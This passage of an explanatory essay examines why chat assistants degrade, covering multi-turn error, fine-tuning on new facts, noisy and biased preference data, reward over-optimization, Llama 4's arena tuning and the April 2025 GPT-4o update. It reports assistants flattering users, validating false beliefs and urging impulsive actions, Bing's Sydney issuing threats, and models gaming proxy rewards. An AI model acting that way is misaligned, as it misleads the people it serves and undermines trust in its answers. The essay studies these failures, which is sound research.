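| Recovers at once | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Halving the slip rate to 1% without teaching the assistant to recover still leaves about 2.0 bad turns in 20. On these assumptions, an assistant that slips twice as often but usually recovers within a couple of turns does better.

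The example assumes that the chance of a slip is the same on every turn and doesn't depend on earlier turns. It also counts all bad turns as equally bad and leaves out the user's possible reactions, such as pointing out the mistake, giving up or getting angry.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which lets the learner act and then asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. The answers go into the dataset, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. For a chat assistant, this would mean writing good replies to conversations in which the assistant has already made mistakes. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include such replies, because the earlier assistant turns are usually good too. Even a dataset full of long conversations may therefore contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

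Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumption that the slip rate is constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, stayed correct through 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs.

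To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models did well after a long history of correct answers but still did worse after wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. For these models, the worked example's assumption of a constant slip rate is too optimistic.

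Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team offers two possible reasons, neither of which is a larger set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation, or not seeing their earlier reasoning may have helped.

### How much quality falls over a conversation

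In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models handle a request that arrives in pieces. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of six tasks, including coding, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into parts. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks how long Jay needs, then supplies one detail per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and must then correct its answer to five.

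The team ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in three formats, producing over 200,000 conversations. Models kept 95.1% of their score on the original instruction when they received its parts as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Scores fell by 39% on average when the parts arrived one per turn. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic.

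Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best-case performance, measured as the 90th percentile of its ten scores on an instruction, fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on their guesses.

The effect of conversation length does not fit well with compounding error, although the problem resembles it. In a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, splitting an instruction into two parts was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into as many as eight made no major difference to reliability. If errors were compounding, the longer conversations should have been much worse. The result fits better with a lack of training on requests that start out incomplete.

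The size of the fall also depends on the test. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) contrasts the 39% with an average loss of 15% on MT-Eval, an earlier test whose requests were not deliberately incomplete at the start. Few real users reveal only one fact per message. But Laban and colleagues point out that their simulated users always gave all the necessary information eventually, which real users may not do.

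Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Access to documents doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports losses for every retrieval method it tested, and the method that found documents best had the largest loss.

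Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the loss in score. They replaced each one with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering roughly a seventh of the average loss, but the change had large effects in both directions. On the tasks scored as right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Coding scores fell, perhaps because the earlier drafts had been useful.

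The strongest support for the data explanation comes from an attempt to fix the problem. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher. The teacher gets the whole request in one message, the student gets the same information spread over several turns, and training moves the student's answers towards the teacher's. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. The method uses no stronger model, so the models already had the necessary ability and lacked training on this kind of conversation. It is not yet known whether such training would help with an angry user or a conversation that runs for hours.

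Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree that models are capable enough, but in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* they blame a misunderstanding between the user and the model. If they are right, clarifying the request before the model answers might be enough. Laban and colleagues tried a crude version of this by adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when given complete instructions.

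Reasoning before answering did not help here. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models and wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions. This is consistent with the result from the adding task, where every turn supplied all the information needed. A model can be unaffected by its earlier mistakes and still answer when it should wait for more details.

Models also do worse on follow-up questions from real users, though this evidence is less controlled. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on medical conversations built from patients' questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Some of the drop may be because follow-up questions are harder.

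In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined 729 GPT-5.2 replies to users in 150 logged conversations. A second model judged that 14.3% of the replies carried over an error or habit from an earlier one, and that this happened at least once in 39.3% of the conversations. In one example, a user asked to switch a program to a different method of analysis, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. But Huang and colleagues also found that 36.4% of user messages could be answered without any of the earlier conversation. Earlier mistakes therefore do less harm in ordinary chats than with the split-up instructions.

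Long conversations can also weaken safety behaviour. In August 2025, a company spokesperson told Gizmodo that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The statement came after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI still said that recognizing risks that emerge gradually was "a difficult, long-term challenge".

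### Examples that stay unlearned

Adding the missing examples helps only if the model learns them. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models until the training loss stopped falling, then tested them on the same examples. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

To score free-text answers automatically, the team turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option and plausible wrong answers as the others. An example counted as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of its attempts, which means never if it had five attempts. This is strict because a model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five attempts right about three-quarters of the time. But choosing an option differs from writing an answer, so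 15.3% is only a rough measure of what the model failed to learn from the training.

Xue and colleagues identify five causes, and each has its own remedy:

- The base model lacks background knowledge that the example depends on. Further pretraining on the missing material raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9.4% to 14.1%, while more rounds of fine-tuning barely helped.
- The example contradicts something the base model already treats as true. Further pretraining on checked sources helped here too, by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.
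- Two examples contradict each other. Keeping them in separate training batches raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points.
- Later examples overwrite earlier ones. Shuffling the data and repeating the neglected parts added 1.2 to 1.5 points.
- The pattern is rare or complicated and needs more training. Adjusting the number of passes to suit each dataset added just under 2 points.

Only the last of these is a simple shortage of practice. Better coverage can even make contradictions more likely, because many writers working on many topics will disagree about what makes a good answer. The tests mostly concern knowledge and reasoning, though, so they provide little evidence about whether models also fail to learn from demonstrations of patience or tact.

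### When new facts do harm

More demonstrations can also make an assistant less truthful. Experts writing sample answers will include facts the base model never learned, so the model practises stating things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether this teaches a model to make up facts.

They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions, such as who founded an organization. They first asked the base model each question with ten different few-shot prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts.

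The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the team stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the models had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes, the models had memorized all the training facts, and the harm was severe. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had got right with every prompt, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on facts it could already recall reliably.

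Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship in a formula that fits their results closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

If a model learns new facts that make up a tenth of its fine-tuning dataset, the percentage of test questions it answers correctly falls by about 0.8 points. The drop is smaller, at about 0.3 points, for kinds of question that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

Removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Among the remaining facts, training on those the base model got right only sometimes led to a higher score (43.6%) than training on those it always got right (40.5%). *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a similar finding, that training on facts a model will probably answer correctly works better than training on everything.

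The experiment used one model and very short answers, and the researchers treated any fall in accuracy as a sign that the model was making things up. Stopping training early also avoids most of the harm, although developers may have reasons to continue. Ouyang and colleagues trained on InstructGPT's demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but labellers preferred answers from models trained for longer.

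Later research suggests how the harm might arise. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that after a model learns a new answer, it becomes more likely to give that answer even in unrelated contexts. It also cites a finding that when a fine-tuned model cannot answer a question, it imitates the replies that accompanied unfamiliar facts in its training data. If those replies were confident, the model learns to guess confidently. Demonstrations that admit ignorance might instead teach it to say when it doesn't know.

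The right examples therefore depend on what the base model has already learned. This matters when the demonstrations come from another model, as most of Olmo 3's did, because a stronger model's correct answers can contain facts that a weaker one never learned.

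## The view that the preference data was poor

Developers train most assistants on comparisons between answers as well as on examples to imitate. If the people or programs making the comparisons favour the wrong answers, a strong base model will become very good at producing them. Hubinger guessed, for example, that Bing's raters had favoured spirited replies.

This view best explains faults that a rater might mistake for virtues, such as flattery, padding and confident guessing. It explains Sydney's threats less well, because few raters would have chosen them. The view can be tested, because a fault that comes from preference data should appear, or get worse, during preference training.

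### Random noise

Labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a separately hired group agreed on 77.3%. If all comparisons were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller chose the more popular answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste, and some from carelessness or error.

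Random labeling errors do less damage than one might expect because they can shrink the reward gap between two answers without changing which one scores higher. Suppose the better answer wins 90% of comparisons, and then 20% of the labels flip at random. The better answer now appears to win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so it falls by about half, from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

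| How often the better answer truly wins | Reward gap with clean labels | With 20% flipped | With 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Label noise shrinks large reward gaps the most. With 20% of labels flipped, no gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however bad the losing answer is. A reward model trained on such labels can still rank answers, but it scores a dreadful answer only slightly below a mediocre one.

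Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the results. Accuracy held up fairly well until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

Wrong preference labels harm the assistant itself only a little at first, then much more as their share grows. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model with DPO, treated a larger reward model's choices as correct, and corrupted a chosen share of them. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.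 Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model.

Real datasets may be close to the steep part. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected published estimates of noise and put the usual range at 20–40%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to look for suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of crowd-worker comparisons, and 48% of SHP, which is drawn from Reddit, but only 4% of HelpSteer and 6% of UltraFeedback.

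Nobody labelled the pairs again, so these figures are not error rates. A program of this kind can flag close calls and unusual tastes as well as real mistakes. Low figures can also mislead, because an annotator with a consistent bias produces labels that are easy to predict and therefore look clean.

Correcting the suspicious labels seems to help. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a test on HH-RLHF in which researchers reversed the 25% of labels that a model disagreed with. DPO on the original labels produced a model that beat its SFT starting point only 51.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% after the labels were reversed. Doing the same with a summarization dataset improved the result by less than a point. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* (2024) describes a similar result for reward models, which did better after researchers reversed the least convincing fifth of the labels.

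UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had critiqued each answer and given it an overall score out of 10, contained a different kind of mistake. In late 2023 the data company Argilla noticed that some answers with a score of 10 had scathing critiques. The code that processed the scores had turned 1s into 10s. Unlike random flips, which affect good and bad answers alike, this error affected only the worst answers and always gave them the top score. Argilla worked around it by averaging GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the dataset's creators later corrected the scores.

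### Systematic bias

More data averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove the labellers' biases. If labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.41 points higher. A million more comparisons from the same labellers will only make that estimate more precise.

A small bias can also grow during training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a shift in preference from 50% to 53%, which might happen if many raters work under the same conditions. The shift adds 0.12 to the reward gap. But reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(gap/β), which is 3.3 when β is 0.1. An assistant that gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the favoured one 77% of the time.

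The best-documented bias in preference data is towards longer answers. Preferred answers in public datasets tend to be longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length. But in one experiment it cites, balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators actually wanted the longer answer.

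Format is harder to classify as a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular collection of training data. When only one answer contained a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Reward models, which judge answers, picked the structured version in 89.5% of test pairs that differed mainly in format. But the human judges in the same experiment also tended to like structure, and the reward models disagreed with them less about format than about any other feature tested.

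In one study, researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add one fault at a time, then collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per fault. The reward models differed most clearly from people on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Broad claims are hard to prove wrong, which may be why vague answers lose fewer comparisons in training data than they should.

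Inconsistent annotators can also bias the data, not just add random noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked about a hard moral question may have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. In the paper's data, the inconsistent answers leaned in one direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

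### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

The standard explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested this on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using those features correctly predicted the labellers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

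Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response labellers would prefer, so the data encouraged sycophancy. But sycophancy was not the main thing to learn from the data, because no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the labellers also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote 266 prompts in which the user states a misconception. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two truthful answers, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the persuasive answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer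 higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

The falsehoods in this test were unusually convincing because each was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The workers could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The result is therefore better evidence of how well skilled flattery can work than of how often ordinary labelling rewards it.

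Newer evidence suggests that the effect depends on who compares the answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets, counting only conversations in which the user made a claim. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

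| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Lean towards agreement, all claims | Lean on moral or interpersonal claims judged invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | annotators recruited in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the lean towards agreement was harmless because the user was right. The main exception was Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Its voters leaned strongly towards the more agreeable reply when the user's moral claim was wrong. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way, so human feedback does not always reward flattery. The result depends heavily on how a developer recruits annotators and what it asks them.

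A more basic objection is that the sycophancy may be there before preference training starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each major training stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were at the end of training.

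Three of those four increases came from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which makes it the best case for blaming preferences:

| Olmo 3, sycophancy score (%) | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or indulges the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

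Even here the preference stage added no more than four points to any score, and the largest increase after SFT came in the final reinforcement learning stage. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that sycophantic agreement in a model of this size more than doubled at the DPO stage. The two studies used different tests, and sycophancy may be several habits with different origins.

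Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look first at pretraining and SFT data. But preference data could still be partly responsible. Other assistants wrote most of Olmo 3's SFT answers, and those assistants had usually had preference training. A new model could learn from their answers the flattery that human raters once rewarded, and neither study tested for this. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it away, whatever its source.

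### AI judges

Developers now get many of their comparisons from language models, which are cheaper than people and less prone to careless mistakes but can be more biased. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the sycophantic version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. An assistant trained on these models' choices could become more flattering than one trained on human votes.

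Some judge biases have faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the best known of these, a preference for whichever answer came first (or second), had almost disappeared from 2026 language models, though all five tested still had a bias related to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its models favoured longer answers while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, so the choice of judge can determine how wordy the assistant becomes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several.

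Written instructions do not reliably prevent poor preference data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model built from the preferences of Gemma, a Google model, which was told to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophantic answers higher scores.

The instructions given to judges can also cause the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose scoring rubrics either emphasized or played down values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with rubrics that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the team had searched for values likely to produce it. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and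 sometimes reduced it.

### Reward over-optimization

Even a reward model that is right most of the time becomes unreliable if training optimizes strongly enough for its scores. The scores then keep rising while the quality of the assistant's answers falls.

The standard measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human votes was too expensive, so the team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them, then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

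They optimized with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" out of 10 samples, but one about a tornado out of 100. Between these two answers, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

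Single questions are erratic, but the averages follow simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how much real quality the early optimization buys, and β how quickly further optimization erodes it. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty of the same name.) Each method has its own values of α and β, which depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the point where real quality peaks.

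| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values chosen only for illustration, quality peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gain of 1.25. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per question. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, far too many to sample in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

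Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models lost accuracy more slowly as the assistant was optimized against them, and more comparisons generally helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A larger assistant gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, so a strong base model did not prevent over-optimization. The KL penalty acted like stopping early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

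The labels in this experiment were perfect because the same gold model produced them and scored the final results. Over-optimization can therefore happen without bad preference data, as long as the reward model has learned imperfectly from a limited sample. Bad labels are a second source of error, making the reward model's score differ further from what people want.

The shape of the curve also helps distinguish noise from bias. Suppose a reward score is real quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance. Raising the score by one point then raises quality by half a point on average, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, which they attribute mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

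DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still be overoptimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive how much a model can gain from a given amount of data. The gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They model the quality of answers as random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no specific information about any others, and the best of 2M draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. The limit on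 KL divergence separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations, however good the data.

Both limits rise slowly. In the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues checked the trend with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. It fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but the team didn't test a consistent bias and used a model's preferences rather than people's.

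### Llama 4 and the chat ranking

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking that companies quote in announcements. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a second-place rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". It had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the model people could download.

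Users soon noticed that the experimental version of Maverick differed from the downloadable one. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version often gave long, cheerful answers full of emoji. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized for human preference. The downloadable version entered the ranking a few days later in about 32nd place.

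The two versions of the model finished some thirty places apart, presumably because of differences in post-training. The higher-ranked version was not necessarily the better assistant. As *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, controlling for length substantially reorders rankings based on crowd votes, and Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to favour answers that agree with them. Meta has not explained how it tuned the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained the model on such votes or just chose a chatty style that voters liked. The downloadable version's low rank doesn't show that its preference data was poor, since many voters may simply have preferred answers with emoji.

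### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious failure the same month, and explained it in more detail. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

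OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

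An example shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and two points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. Neither signal has changed, but training now favors flattery for as long as it runs.

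OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as its training. The new model did well on standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal that users were rewarding the wrong thing. None of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

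This is the best-documented case of user feedback making an assistant worse, but the diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company did not publish how it weighted the signals or a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The assistant's memory feature may also have contributed in some conversations.

There is a good case for using user ratings as a training reward, although some critics concluded that they should never serve as one. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI had called the signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users know whether an answer solved their problem, which a hired labeller can only guess, and they report failures that no developer thought to test for. A thumbs-up is riskier, because users may be pleased by either help or flattery. A developer can combine ratings with accuracy checks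 and a direct penalty for sycophancy, and test again whenever the mixture changes.

OpenAI promised to do some of this. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good, and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction will restrain flattery only if flattered users eventually become dissatisfied, and some may not.

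## The view that a weaker substitute for RLHF was used

A developer with good examples and sound preference data can still produce a poor assistant by training on them with a weaker method than RLHF. Gwern took a version of this view of Bing Chat, which he thought Microsoft had trained to imitate sample dialogues, without reinforcement learning.

In full RLHF, the model writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and training makes similar answers more or less likely. The changed model then writes new answers, so a bad habit picked up during training soon shows up in them and lowers their scores. Researchers call answers from the current version of the model on-policy, and answers from a person, another model or a much earlier version off-policy. The substitutes for full RLHF all leave out some part of this loop.

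| Method | What the model trains on | Does it learn from its own mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | Written answers to copy | No |
| FeedME | Written answers, plus top-rated answers from earlier models | No |
| Best-of-n | Nothing; a judge picks among its answers at the time of use | No |
| Rejection sampling | Those of its own answers that a judge accepts | No, only from its successes |
| DPO | A fixed set of better and worse answers | Only if the set contains them |
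| RLHF with PPO | Scores for answers it has just written | Yes, throughout training |

### SFT alone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy one answer per prompt. The model writes no answers of its own during this training, so the mistakes it would make in them never appear.

SFT also teaches a model to reproduce the faults in its examples about as often as they occur. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. If 40% of the example answers to some kind of question are careless and the rest are careful, a model that fits the examples perfectly will be careless 40% of the time. If a reward model scores the careful answers one point higher and β is 0.5, the exact solution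 to the RLHF objective makes 92% of answers careful.

SFT and RLHF measure the distance between the model and its target in opposite directions. SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence, which is large when the data contain an answer to which the model gives almost no probability, so the model spreads its probability over everything in the data. RLHF in effect minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the model often writes something that the ideal model would not, so the model can do well by sticking to one good kind of answer.

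### FeedME

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, a model it offered to developers in 2022, with a method between SFT and RLHF called FeedME. FeedME was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Many outside researchers assumed that the model had been through RLHF and blamed RLHF for its oddities. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note that the InstructGPT models it sold were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method from the published one, but it explained the difference only later.

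FeedME uses human judgement only as a filter. If labellers rate 100 answers and give ten of them full marks, the model trains on those ten. Answers rated 6 and answers rated 1 are both discarded, so the model gets no information about which were worse or why. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. The new model was therefore trained to imitate its predecessors' best answers, and may have picked up their habits too.

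OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO against a reward model, on 28 November 2022. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares it with its predecessor. In one test, the models labelled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model did slightly better, at 91.6% against 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and roughly equal to what the older model achieved with examples.

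The newer model could also write rhyming verse on request, which the older one mostly failed to do. This modestly supports Gwern's use of rhyme as a sign of RLHF. The newer model's outputs were also about 65% longer, and when asked for a one-sentence summary, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model.

RLHF seems to have made the model easier to instruct without teaching it much. Leike makes a similar point in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, saying that people rated the new model's answers more highly but that it was not "fundamentally more capable" than its base model. The comparison does not isolate the method's effect, because the two models may also have had different training data, and Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for the newer one.

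### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

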